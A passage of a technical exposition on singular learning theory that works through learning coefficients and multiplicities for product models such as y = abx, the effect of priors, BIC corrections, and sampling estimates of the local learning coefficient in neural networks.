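| 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0230 | 0.00230 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.00693 | 0.000693 |

The multiplicity changes abruptly when the true slope c₀ moves away from zero, but the volume at a fixed ε changes gradually. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the tolerance on the slope is 0.01, so a true slope of 0.01 is hardly distinguishable from zero and gives nearly the same volume. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the tolerance is 0.001, and the two volumes are clearly different.

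The one-parameter model y = cx with a uniform prior has volumes of 0.01 and 0.001 at each of the four slopes. At c₀ = 0.5, y = abx has less prior probability near the truth than y = cx, even though the two models have the same λ and m.

The likelihood of the data also depends only on c. So for every data set, y = abx with a uniform prior on a and b has the same marginal likelihood and makes the same predictions as y = cx with the prior density −½ log|c|. When the true function is zero, the true set of this second model is the single point c = 0. It has no crossing and no redundancy, yet V(ε) still contains the logarithm, because the prior density is infinite at c = 0.

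Gaussian weights produce the same effect. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the product of two independent mean-zero normal variables has a density involving a modified Bessel function of the second kind. If both variables have variance 1, this density grows like (1/π) log(1/|c|) as c approaches zero.

Statisticians choose priors of this shape when they expect most effects to be zero. The horseshoe prior multiplies a normal variable by an independent random scale, and its density also has a logarithmic peak at zero. *The Horseshoe+ Estimator of Ultra-Sparse Signals* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2015) adds a second random scale, which makes the peak sharper. It proves that when the true effect is exactly zero, the estimated distribution approaches the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence faster than the usual rate.

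### Singular models and singular points

"Singularity lowers complexity" is correct for y = abx if "singularity" refers to the model. For every true slope strictly between −1 and 1, the model is singular and λ is 1/2, half its value in a regular two-parameter model.

This reduction is relative to the number of parameters. Writing the slope as a product adds a parameter without changing λ, so by that measure the model is no simpler than y = cx.

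If "singularity" means a singular point of the true set, the cusp and the three lines support the statement, but y = abx does not. Its true set has a singular point only when the true slope is zero, and λ is then the same as for any other true slope.

The word has a third use, for singular points of the set of functions that a model can represent. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) study such points in neural networks in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, and call this notion and the one in singular learning theory "different and incomparable". A parameter can be singular because of extra degrees of freedom, or because the map from parameters to functions is stationary in some direction, and in both cases the set of functions may be smooth. In y = abx, for example, the functions form an interval of slopes, and c = 0 is an ordinary interior point.

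Conversely, the set of functions can have a singular point that λ does not register. In the one-parameter model

y = (4w² − 1)(x₁ + wx₂),

with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, the functions form a curve that passes through the zero function twice, at w = 1/2 and at w = −1/2, in different directions. The curve crosses itself there. But K = (4w² − 1)²(1 + w²) has an ordinary quadratic minimum at each of these parameters, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as for a regular one-parameter model.

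Graziani finds the same pattern in polynomial networks. In one of them, three separate families of parameters give the same singular function. All of them have the largest rank that the symmetries allow, so λ keeps the network's usual value of 4. The local learning coefficient at a parameter depends only on the map near that parameter, so other branches that pass through the same function do not affect it.

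A cusp in the set of functions is different, because the map from parameters to functions has zero derivative there. The model y = w²x₁ + w³x₂ has a cusp at w = 0. When the true function is zero, K = w⁴ + w⁶ and λ is 1/4, half the value for a regular one-parameter model.

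## How does the answer change with more factors, higher powers or another prior?

Adding factors to y = abx leaves λ at 1/2 and raises only the multiplicity. Squaring one factor halves λ. A prior that vanishes on the true set can raise λ to the regular value or higher. The table lists these variants and a few others, all with a true function of zero. The prior is uniform unless the first column gives another density. The last column is the prior probability that K is at most 10⁻⁴.

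| Model | K, up to constant factors | d/2 | λ | m | V(10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = abx | a²b² | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.0561 |
| y = w₁w₂w₃x | w₁²w₂²w₃² | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.162 |
| y = ab²x | a²b⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.190 |
| y = a tanh(bx) | a²b² | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | depends on inputs |
| y = a tanh(bx + c) | a²(b² + c²) | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 | depends on inputs |
| y = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ | a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂² | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.00263 |
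| y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x | (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0199 |
| y = abx, density ∝ \|a\| | a²b² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0199 |
| y = abx, density ∝ \|a\|\|b\| | a²b² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.00102 |
| y = abx, density ∝ a²b² | a²b² | 1 | 3/2 | 2 | 0.0000148 |

### Longer chains

The model y = w₁w₂⋯w_L x multiplies its input by L parameters in turn. Its potential is w₁²w₂²⋯w_L², so every k_j is 1 and every h_j is 0. All L coordinates tie at 1/2, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = L. The waiting-time formula for equal rates gives the exact volume. With s = ½ log(1/ε),

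V(ε) = √ε [1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(L−1)/(L−1)!].

The logarithms have a large effect when there are many factors. With ten factors, 98 per cent of the prior lies within ε = 10⁻⁴ of the truth, because a product of ten random numbers between −1 and 1 is nearly always tiny. The figure is 5.6 per cent for two factors and 1 per cent for y = cx. With ten factors, the slope of log V against log ε is only 0.013 at this tolerance, and it doesn't come within 0.1 of its limit, 1/2, until ε is below about 10⁻³⁸. For such a model, λ gives very little information about V at any tolerance that could matter in practice.

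If the true slope c₀ is not zero, no factor can vanish on the true set. That set is then smooth, and the pair (λ, m) is (1/2, 1) for every L. The volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ √ε (log 1/|c₀|)^(L−1) / (L−1)!,

which at c₀ = 1/2 is 0.69√ε for two factors and 0.0096√ε for five. A long chain gains its prior probability near zero by giving up probability at larger slopes.

### Matrices in place of numbers

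Two published formulas contain the chain as a special case, which allows a check. One is for reduced rank regression, the model y = BAx in which A is an H × M matrix and B an N × H matrix. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, tabulate the λ and m that Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived for it. Let r be the rank of the true matrix. If none of M + r, N + r and H + r exceeds the sum of the other two dimensions, then

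λ = MN/2 − (H + r − M − N)²/8,

with a further 1/8 when M + N + H + r is odd. The multiplicity is 2 in the odd case and 1 in the even case.

For y = abx, all three dimensions are 1. If the true function is zero, then r = 0, so the sum is 3, which is odd, and the formula gives λ = 1/2 − 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 and m = 2. If the true slope is nonzero, then r = 1, and the formula gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Both results agree with the direct calculations.

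The other formula is for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives it for arbitrary layer widths. When the L + 1 widths (input and output included) are all equal and the true matrix is zero, it reduces to

λ = a(L − a)/(4L) + s²/(4L) − q/4, m = a(L − a) + 1.

Here s is the sum of the widths, q is the sum of their squares, and a is what remains of s after subtracting the largest multiple of L that is strictly below it. In the chain every width is 1, so s = q = L + 1 and, for L of at least 2, a = 1. Hence

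λ = [(L − 1) + (L + 1)² − L(L + 1)]/(4L) = 2L/(4L) = 1/2,

and m = (L − 1) + 1 = L. (Aoyagi's theorem for networks with constant terms in each layer adds half the number of outputs to λ. The chain has no constant terms.)

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) showed in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that λ for a deep linear network is half the codimension of the true set. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set's largest pieces. The true set of the chain consists of the L hyperplanes w_j = 0, which have codimension 1, so λ = 1/2 at any depth. This is the simplest case of a more general result. For layers of width d and a zero truth, the codimension is d(d + 1)/2 for any number of layers greater than d. The formula for λ relies on the layers being linear. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound,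 and the cusp, for example, has codimension 1 but λ = 5/12.

Their formula for the multiplicity lacks the +1 in Aoyagi's formula, so it gives L − 1 for the chain, which contradicts the exact volume. The multiplicity m equals the number of pieces of the true set for the chain, but not in general. With four layers of width 2, the true set has six pieces of the largest dimension and m is 5.

Factoring a matrix can bring λ below its value for the direct parametrization, whereas writing a slope as a product ab does not bring λ below the 1/2 of y = cx. For a 2 × 2 matrix C, the model y = Cx has a learning coefficient of 2, because C has four entries. Suppose C is instead written as a product BA of two 2 × 2 matrices. If the true matrix is zero, the pairs with BA = 0 form a set of dimension 5 in a space of dimension 8, so λ = 3/2. If the true matrix is invertible, λ is still 2.

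### Squaring one factor

The model y = ab²x has K = a²b⁴, the potential w₁²w₂⁴ from the proof of the rule, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. It has lost none of its flexibility. Since a carries the sign, ab² takes every value from −1 to 1, and the model contains exactly the same functions as y = abx and y = cx. (Squaring a as well would give λ = 1/4 and m = 2, but it would exclude negative slopes.)

The prior density of the slope explains the lower value. For fixed b, the product c = ab² is uniform between −b² and b². Averaging over b gives the density

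p(c) = ½ (|c|^(−1/2) − 1).

For y = w³x, the density of the slope c grows as a negative power of |c| near c = 0, which lowers λ. At a nonzero slope the density is finite and λ is 1/2, as before.

The learning coefficient drops from 1/2 to 1/4 because the prediction has no first-order response to b anywhere on the line b = 0. Redundancy cannot explain the drop, because there is just as much of it when the true slope is 1/2. The crossing cannot explain it either, because the local learning coefficient is already 1/4 at points away from it, such as (1/2, 0).

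Graziani generalizes the example to a network with one hidden unit, y = ba^r x^r, where r is at least 2. When the true function is zero, λ = 1/(2r) and m = 1. When it is any other function that the network can produce with parameters inside the square, λ = 1/2. With r = 10, the two values are 0.05 and 0.5. Because 1/(2r) approaches 0 as r grows, λ has no positive lower bound across two-parameter models.

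### A nonlinear unit

When the true function is zero, the small network y = a tanh(bx) has the same pair (λ, m) as y = abx. We saw this for inputs between 0 and 1, and it also holds for other inputs. When |b| ≤ 1, the absolute value of tanh(bx) lies between |b tanh x| and |bx|, so K is comparable to a²b², and Lin's comparison principle gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The tanh model no longer behaves like the linear model when the true function is not zero. Suppose the true function is a₀ tanh(b₀x), with a₀ and b₀ both nonzero, and the inputs come in at least two nonzero sizes. Then only (a₀, b₀) and (−a₀, −b₀) give the true function, and the Fisher matrix is invertible at both, so λ = 1. In the linear model, infinitely many pairs (a, b) give the true function whatever its slope. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (Watanabe, 2000) notes more generally that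 the Fisher matrix of a network with one hidden layer is singular exactly when fewer hidden units would suffice.

Hidden units usually have a bias, a constant added to their input. For one input, one output and one such unit, Watanabe's general bound for positive priors is λ ≤ 1/2 when the truth is zero. The rule for products gives the exact pair. If the inputs are not all equal, y = a tanh(bx + c) has a potential comparable to a²(b² + c²). The factor a² has the pair (1/2, 1), and b² + c² has (1, 1). The product has the pair with the smaller λ, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The bias removes the logarithm because the second factor is now small only when both b and c are small.

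### Sums of products

As before, the values of λ add when K is a sum of terms on separate coordinates with independent priors. The multiplicities follow a slightly different rule. Suppose there are M terms with pairs (λ_i, m_i). The integral of exp(−nK) is the product of the M separate integrals, and each behaves like n^(−λ_i) (log n)^(m_i−1). The powers of log n add up to the sum of the m_i − 1, so

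λ = λ₁ + … + λ_M, m = m₁ + … + m_M − M + 1.

For example, the model y = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, has K = a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂². Each term has learning coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2, so the model has λ = 1 and m = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The regular model y = ax₁ + bx₂ also has λ = 1, but its multiplicity is 1. The prior probability that K < 10⁻⁴ is about 33 times as large for the model with products as for the regular model.

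This result requires separate inputs. If both products multiply the same input, then K = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)², which is not a sum of separate terms. The model is then reduced rank regression with one input, one output and two hidden units, and the formula for that model gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Adding the second product removes the logarithm that appears with only one, because the sum of two independent products has a finite prior density at zero.

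### Test responses

The item response model of Suzuki and colleagues is a practical example of a sum of products. The log odds that respondent i answers item j correctly are a_j(θ_i − b_j), where a_j is the item's discrimination, b_j is its difficulty and θ_i is the respondent's ability. Only the differences θ_i − b_j matter, so θ₁ is fixed at 0. With M items and N respondents, this leaves 2M + N − 1 parameters.

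The earlier values for one respondent and true probabilities of 1/2 follow from the sum rule. Each of the M items contributes a term a_j²b_j² with the pair (1/2, 2), so λ = M/2 and m = 2M − M + 1 = M + 1. If R of the items have a true probability other than 1/2, their true products a_jb_j are nonzero. The true set for each of these R items is a hyperbola with the pair (1/2, 1), so λ stays at M/2 and m falls to M − R + 1.

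When there is a second respondent and all the true probabilities are 1/2, λ is still M/2, but the multiplicity m becomes 1. Item j contributes a_j² times the sum of (b_j − θ_i)² over all respondents, and that sum is zero only if the difficulty b_j equals every ability θ_i. More numbers therefore have to be small at once, as with the bias in the tanh unit.

These values do not grow with the number of respondents. With 20 items and 100 respondents there are 139 parameters, so half the parameter count is 69.5, yet λ is 10. If one item instead has a true probability of 0.6 for every respondent, its discrimination must be nonzero, so any difference in ability changes the model's predictions. The 99 free abilities must therefore equal θ₁ on the true set, which adds 99/2 to λ and brings it to 59.5. With the abilities fixed, the other 19 items each contribute a term a_j²b_j² again, and m rises to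 20.

The earlier formula λ(P) = (rank I(P) + S(P))/2 gives the same value. S(P) counts the items with zero discrimination and a difficulty equal to every ability. If all 19 other items are of this kind, the Fisher matrix has rank 100, and λ = (100 + 19)/2 = 59.5. If one of them has a different difficulty, it contributes an ordinary square a_j² to K. The rank then rises by 1, S(P) falls by 1, and λ stays the same.

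These results treat a complete table of answers from all N respondents as one observation, and n counts independent repetitions of the whole table with N fixed. In most testing, the number of respondents grows instead, which limits the use of these results for real tests.

### Priors that vanish on the true set

As we saw, a prior can change λ only if it vanishes or becomes infinite somewhere on the true set.

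The prior density |a||b| on the square vanishes along both axes, so h = (1, 1) and both ratios are (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Hence λ = 1, and y = abx no longer has a smaller λ than a regular two-parameter model. The exact volume is ε(1 + log(1/ε)), which still has a logarithmic factor that the regular model lacks.

A prior that vanishes only on the line a = 0, with density proportional to |a|, has much less effect. Now h = (1, 0), and the ratios are 1 and 1/2. The prior is still positive on the line b = 0 away from the origin, so λ stays at 1/2, but m drops to 1 because the two ratios are no longer equal. A prior raises λ only if it vanishes on every part of the true set where the smallest ratio occurs.

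A prior density proportional to a²b² gives h = (2, 2) and λ = 3/2, which exceeds d/2 = 1. The bound λ ≤ d/2 does not apply because this prior is zero at every true parameter. At ε = 10⁻⁴, y = abx with this prior has less than a fifth of the regular model's prior probability near the truth.

None of these priors changes λ when the true slope is nonzero, because they are all positive on the hyperbola ab = c₀. The density |a||b| makes zero a particularly unlikely slope, because it gives c = ab the density 2|c| log(1/|c|), which vanishes at c = 0. Under the uniform prior, the density of c peaks there.

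Such priors occur in practice. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table of non-negative numbers by a product of two matrices with non-negative entries, often with gamma priors. A gamma density is proportional to u^(φ−1) e^(−θu), where φ is its shape and θ its rate, so near zero it behaves like our weights with h = φ − 1. Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki (2026), in *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference*, use a result from *Variational Approximation Error in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) for a true matrix of zero and a potential comparable to the squared error. For an M × H matrix times an H × N matrix with shapes φ_U and φ_V,

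λ = H · min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V)/2.

For a single product, λ is min(φ_U, φ_V)/2. If both shapes are 1, 2 or 3, λ is 1/2, 1 or 3/2 respectively, as in the examples above. If both are 1/2, the density is infinite at zero and λ falls to 1/4. The rates don't affect λ.

### Jeffreys' prior

Jeffreys' prior has a density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, so it vanishes at singular parameters. It does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Watanabe compared it with positive priors, for which λ is at most d/2, and found that Jeffreys' prior gives either λ > d/2, or λ = d/2 with m = 1. For networks with one hidden layer that can represent the truth, he finds λ = d/2 and m = 1, even where the Fisher matrix is degenerate.

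The model y = a tanh(bx), with a true function of zero, shows how this comes about. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are tanh(bx) and ax(1 − tanh²(bx)). For small b these are approximately

bx − b³x³/3 and a(x − b²x³).

The two derivatives are proportional to leading order, so the determinant depends on what remains after subtracting b/a times the second from the first. This remainder is (2/3)b³x³. If the inputs have at least two different nonzero magnitudes, the determinant is therefore comparable to a²b⁶, and Jeffreys' prior is comparable to |a||b|³. With k = (1, 1) and h = (1, 3), the ratios are 1 and 2, so λ = 1 = d/2 and m = 1. A uniform prior gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

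Watanabe concluded that positive priors are better for prediction and Jeffreys' prior is better for identifying the true model. This comparison cannot be made for y = abx, because its Fisher determinant is zero at every parameter. The density that defines Jeffreys' prior is therefore zero everywhere and cannot be normalized. Jeffreys' prior does exist for the slope c in y = cx. The Fisher information is constant there, so the prior is uniform on c, and λ = 1/2, the regular value for one parameter.

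## What does a value of 1/2 predict about learning, and from what sample size?

For y = abx with a true function of zero, λ = 1/2 predicts that a Bayesian learner's average prediction error falls like 1/(2n), where n is the number of observations. A regular two-parameter model has an error of about 1/n. Both values are limits for large n, and y = abx approaches its limit slowly. At n = 10,000, its error is still about 0.40/n.

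### Watanabe's two theorems

Let the data be n independent pairs (x_i, y_i) from the true distribution. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

F_n = −log ∫ p(y₁|x₁,w) ⋯ p(y_n|x_n,w) φ(w) dw.

The true distribution itself would score nS_n on the same data, where S_n, the empirical entropy, is the average of −log q(y_i|x_i). Watanabe proved that

F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n,

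where the random term R_n converges in distribution as n grows. The terms between nS_n and R_n are the price of not knowing the parameter in advance. For y = abx they come to ½ log n − log log n, and for the regular two-parameter model they come to log n.

The second theorem concerns prediction. A Bayesian learner predicts with the average of p(y|x,w) over the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each parameter fits the data. The generalization error G_n is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to this averaged prediction, and Watanabe's result is that

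n E[G_n] → λ.

Both theorems assume a prior with bounded support and an analytic log ratio log(q/p) with finite fourth moments. The second also limits how often the log ratio can be very large. For y = abx, the log ratio is a²b²x² − 2abxy, a polynomial in the parameters, and all the conditions hold if the inputs are bounded. In a later review, Watanabe extends the free energy formula to true distributions that the model cannot represent, if the mean of the log ratio controls its variance.

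There is a short argument for the second formula, which *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches. The predicted probability of observation n + 1 is the ratio of two successive marginal likelihoods, so

E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1} − F_n] − S,

where S is the entropy of the truth. The difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is about λ/n. This makes the result plausible but does not prove it, because a bounded remainder could still change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next. Watanabe's second theorem rules that out.

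### The exact integral without noise

We can see how quickly the limit arrives by replacing the data with their average. The marginal likelihood, relative to the truth, then becomes the integral Z(n) of exp(−nK) against the prior. For y = abx we already have the density of K, which is log(1/t)/(4√t) for t between 0 and 1, so

Z(n) = ¼ ∫₀¹ e^(−nt) t^(−1/2) log(1/t) dt.

Extending the upper limit to infinity changes Z(n) by less than e^(−n)/(4n²). The extended integral is a derivative of the gamma function at 1/2, and it gives

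Z(n) = (√π / (4√n)) · (log n + γ + log 4),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The same calculation for y = cx gives √π/(2√n), and for the regular model y = ax₁ + bx₂ it gives π/(4n).

| Model | −log Z, n = 10² | n = 10⁴ | n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = abx | 1.23 | 3.01 | 4.96 |
| y = cx | 2.42 | 4.73 | 7.03 |
| y = ax₁ + bx₂ | 4.85 | 9.45 | 14.06 |

At n = 10⁴, the two-term formula ½ log n − log log n gives 2.38 for y = abx, while the exact value is 3.01. The difference is the bounded term that the formula omits, which tends to log(4/√π) ≈ 0.81 as n grows.

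Differentiating log Z(n) gives the average of K when exp(−nK) reweights the prior. Multiplied by n, this average is

½ − 1/(log n + γ + log 4).

For y = abx, the average equals 0.35 at n = 10², 0.41 at n = 10⁴ and 0.44 at n = 10⁶. It comes within 0.01 of 1/2 only when n exceeds about 4 × 10⁴². For y = cx and the regular model, the corresponding averages are already 1/2 and 1 at n = 100, up to exponentially small errors. The slow convergence for y = abx therefore comes entirely from the logarithm.

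*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* describes Watanabe's theory as "inherently asymptotic" and develops a version for finite samples.

### What noise changes

With real data we can again work with the slope c = ab alone. To keep the formulas short, suppose that every input is +1 or −1. Let ĉ be the least-squares slope, the average of x_i y_i. The likelihood of slope c, relative to the true slope of zero, is

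exp(nĉ² − n(c − ĉ)²).

Since the noise has variance 1/2, u = √(2n) · ĉ is a standard normal variable. Integrating the relative likelihood against the prior density −½ log|c| gives

F_n − nS_n = ½ log n − log(log n + C(u)) + log(4/√π) − u²/2,

again up to an exponentially small error. The function C(u) does not depend on n. It equals γ + log 4 ≈ 1.96 when u = 0 and about 1.11 when the estimate is one standard error from zero. Its average over data sets is γ + log 2 ≈ 1.27.

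The noise therefore does not change λ or m. In the limit, the noise subtracts half the square of a standard normal variable from the free energy, an average reduction of ½.

The average prediction error follows from the growth of the free energy with n. It is approximately

n E[G_n] ≈ ½ − 1/(log n + 1.27),

or 0.33, 0.40 and 0.43 at n = 10², 10⁴ and 10⁶. For y = cx with a uniform prior the value is 0.5 at all three sizes. So when the true function is zero, y = abx predicts slightly better than y = cx, because its prior favours small slopes.

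A true slope of 0.01 is practically indistinguishable from zero until the sample size n is around 10⁴, when n times the squared slope reaches 1. When n is much smaller, the free energy behaves as if the multiplicity m were 2.

### What BIC gets wrong

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the log marginal likelihood by the maximum log likelihood minus a penalty of (d/2) log n. Gideon Schwarz introduced it in 1978. It relies on a quadratic approximation that fails for singular models.

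Drton and Plummer show BIC's failure in a simulation in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013). Their model is a mixture of two normal distributions with known variance and three parameters, the two means and the mixing weight. They computed the marginal likelihood of 200 data sets per sample size, for sample sizes from 50 to 100, and plotted twice its logarithm, relative to the truth, against log n. BIC predicts a slope of −3. The slope was −2.98 when the data came from two well-separated components. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it was −1.62, close to the −1.5 that λ = 3/4 predicts. So in some singular models the effect of λ is visible with 100 or fewer observations.

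A common correction to BIC replaces the parameter count d with the dimension of the set of distributions in the model. For y = abx that dimension is 1, which gives the correct ½ log n but misses the log log n term. In other models the correction also gets λ wrong. Drton and Plummer consider reduced rank regression with five responses and three predictors. With a maximum rank of 3, half the dimension is 15/2, but λ is only 9/2 when the true matrix is zero. BIC tends to choose ranks that are too small because it overpenalizes larger ranks in this way.

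The correct λ is also hard to use because it depends on the truth that the statistician is trying to identify. Estimating the truth first does not help. For y = abx, the estimated slope is almost never exactly zero, so we would almost always conclude that m = 1, even if the true slope is zero.

Drton and Plummer's answer, the singular BIC or sBIC, averages over the possible truths. Suppose that we are comparing y = abx with the model that always predicts zero. Let L₀ be the likelihood of the zero model and L_max the maximum likelihood of y = abx. There are two candidate approximations to the marginal likelihood of y = abx:

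- A₀ = L_max (log n)/√n, if the true slope is zero,
- A₁ = L_max/√n, if it is not.

sBIC takes their weighted average L, using as weights the approximate marginal likelihoods of the two models:

L = (A₀L₀ + A₁L)/(L₀ + L).

L appears on both sides, but the equation is quadratic and has exactly one positive solution. When the data clearly show a nonzero slope, L_max is far larger than L₀ and the solution is close to A₁. When the estimated slope is zero, L is close to A₀.

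Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, can be computed without knowing λ. It averages the negative log likelihood over a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power β below 1. With β = 1/log n, this average has the same leading terms as the free energy.

The next table compares the penalties for y = abx at n = 10⁴ when the estimated slope is exactly zero.

| Method | Penalty |
|---|---|
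| Exact marginal likelihood | 3.01 |
| BIC with d = 2 | 9.21 |
| BIC with dimension 1 | 4.61 |
| sBIC | 2.46 |
| WBIC | 3.58 |

BIC with d = 2 understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 500, while sBIC and WBIC are off by factors of less than 2. Imai (2019) notes in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* that, as the sample grows, sBIC's error in the log marginal likelihood stays bounded, but WBIC's can grow like √log n in singular models. However, sBIC requires the learning coefficients, or at least bounds on them, and for most models nobody has calculated them.

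### Estimating λ by sampling

For a neural network, researchers usually estimate the local learning coefficient at the parameter w* that training has reached. The method of Lau and colleagues relies on the fact we used for y = abx: n times the average of K tends to λ. Let L_n(w) be the average of −log p(y_i|x_i,w) over the data. The estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)).

The average is over parameters w drawn with probability proportional to

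exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

Here γ is a setting that keeps the samples near w*, not Euler's constant as before. Drawing the samples exactly is impossible in a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, gradient descent on small batches of data with random noise added at every step. They applied the estimator to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and to image models and transformer language models.

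Even perfect sampling would not give exactly 1/2 for y = abx. With β = 1/log n, the effective sample size is only n/log n. If we ignore noise and sample the whole square, the estimate is 0.39 at n = 10⁴ and 0.42 at n = 10⁶.

Imai measured the errors of several estimators of λ on the mixture of two normal distributions, using data from a single component, for which λ is exactly 0.75. One estimator, based on the variance of the log likelihood under the tempered posterior, averaged 0.835 over 1,000 simulated data sets of size 50 and 0.764 at size 1,000. Its standard deviation was 0.14 at both sizes. The theory predicts this persistent spread, because the estimator's variance falls only like 1/log n. Averaging over many independent data sets reduces the variance much faster, but requires being able to generate new data.

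Imprecise sampling adds further error in networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning before it was numerically stable.

Despite these errors, the estimates can be useful for comparing solutions. Take two regions of parameter space whose best parameters have losses L_A and L_B and local learning coefficients λ_A and λ_B. The log odds that the posterior assigns to A over B are approximately

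n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

If region A has a loss 0.001 higher than region B but a learning coefficient 2 lower, the posterior favours A until n is just under 20,000 and B afterwards. Watanabe calls such jumps phase transitions. If the two losses are equal, the posterior favours the region with the smaller learning coefficient.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to use this preference to control what a network learns. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested brackets, on data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One checks the nesting, and the other only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the local learning coefficient of each solution, then changed the training data to raise the coefficient of the solution they did not want. Retraining on the new data shifted the proportion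 of networks that learned each algorithm.

Researchers can also follow λ̂ during training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize. In small networks with quadratic units, the estimated coefficient tracked the onset of generalization. According to Levine, researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a billion-parameter language model.

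### Does a large network ever reach the limit?

A parameter with a very small effect on the predictions contributes to λ in full, but its effect may not be detectable until the sample is very large. For example, the model y = ax₁ + 0.001·bx₂ is regular and has λ = 1. At n = 10⁴, n times the average of K is only 0.503, because the data barely constrain b. It reaches 1.00 at n = 10⁸. At ordinary sample sizes, 1/2 therefore describes the model much better than the limiting value of 1.

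Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that something similar happens in neural networks on a far larger scale. (SLT stands for singular learning theory.) The example is a network with 128 hidden units and 256 parameters,

y = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

with normally distributed inputs and a true function of zero. Vaintrob gives its learning coefficient as 64. If every a_i is zero, the b_i can take any values, so at most 128 directions matter and λ is at most 64.

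The next step is to write the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials. These are uncorrelated under normal inputs, so K is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh, the squared coefficient of degree k shrinks roughly like e^(−π√k), and n observations cannot detect a term whose squared coefficient is much smaller than 1/n. The number of detectable terms therefore grows only like (log n)². Since tanh has only odd terms, detecting 128 of them requires going up to degree 255, which by this estimate takes about 6 × 10²¹ observations. Until then, λ̂ should stay below 64 and grow roughly like (log n)². Vaintrob's sampling experiment agreed with this growth, though Vaintrob cautions that such sampling is "notoriously finicky".

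The value 64 is wrong, however, and Vaintrob has since withdrawn it while maintaining the objection. It is only an upper bound, and a much smaller bound follows from parameters at which all the b_i are small:

1. Require every |b_i| to be at most η = ε^(1/46). The prior probability of this is η^128.
2. The term of degree k in the output is then at most of order η^k. Since η²³ = √ε, the terms of degree 23 and above are small enough automatically.
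3. The eleven odd terms from degree 1 to degree 21 each restrict the a_i. The restriction for degree k has probability of order √ε/η^k, or η^(23−k).
4. Multiplying these probabilities gives η^(128+132) = η^260 = ε^(260/46).

So λ is at most 260/46, or about 5.65. The earlier counting bound for networks with one hidden layer, which is exact in the known single-input cases, gives the same number.

This correction weakens the original argument. Eleven odd terms reach only degree 21, and by Vaintrob's estimate about two million observations are enough to detect them. Counting terms therefore no longer proves that λ̂ stays far below its limit at realistic sample sizes.

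But the correction also gives a different reason to expect a slow approach to the limit. The parameters responsible for the value 5.65 have b_i of order n^(−1/46), which is 0.74 for a million observations and still 0.37 for 10²⁰. The region of small b_i that determines the limit is therefore hardly distinct from the rest of parameter space at any realistic n. Despite the error in the example, Vaintrob's broader point still holds that we may learn little from λ about such a network at the sample sizes people use.

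Vaintrob's criticism is narrower than the post's title suggests. Vaintrob accepts that free energy governs Bayesian generalization and that λ̂ is a sound measure of the volume of good parameters at a finite tolerance, but rejects the assumption that λ̂ mainly reflects the geometry of a singularity. An earlier comment, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, compares that assumption to treating every physical system as a harmonic oscillator, which is accurate only in a limit that may not apply.

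The post also exempts highly symmetric tasks on linear models, and models with up to about 20 parameters. The model y = abx is linear in x and has two parameters, so the objection does not apply to it. Watanabe makes a related concession that even a huge sample is "far smaller than the infinity" for a deep network.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Both of Watanabe's theorems describe a learner that averages over the posterior. Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which ends at a single parameter. The error predicted from λ can be wrong for such a learner, even in a one-parameter model.

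For y = w³x with a true function of zero, λ = 1/6, so the Bayesian error is close to 1/(6n) for large n. If we instead choose the w that minimizes the squared error on the data, the fitted slope w³ is the least-squares slope ĉ, as it is for y = cx. The average error is then E[ĉ²] = 1/(2n), three times the Bayesian error. The errors differ because the cube changes the prior on the slope, which the least-squares fit doesn't use.

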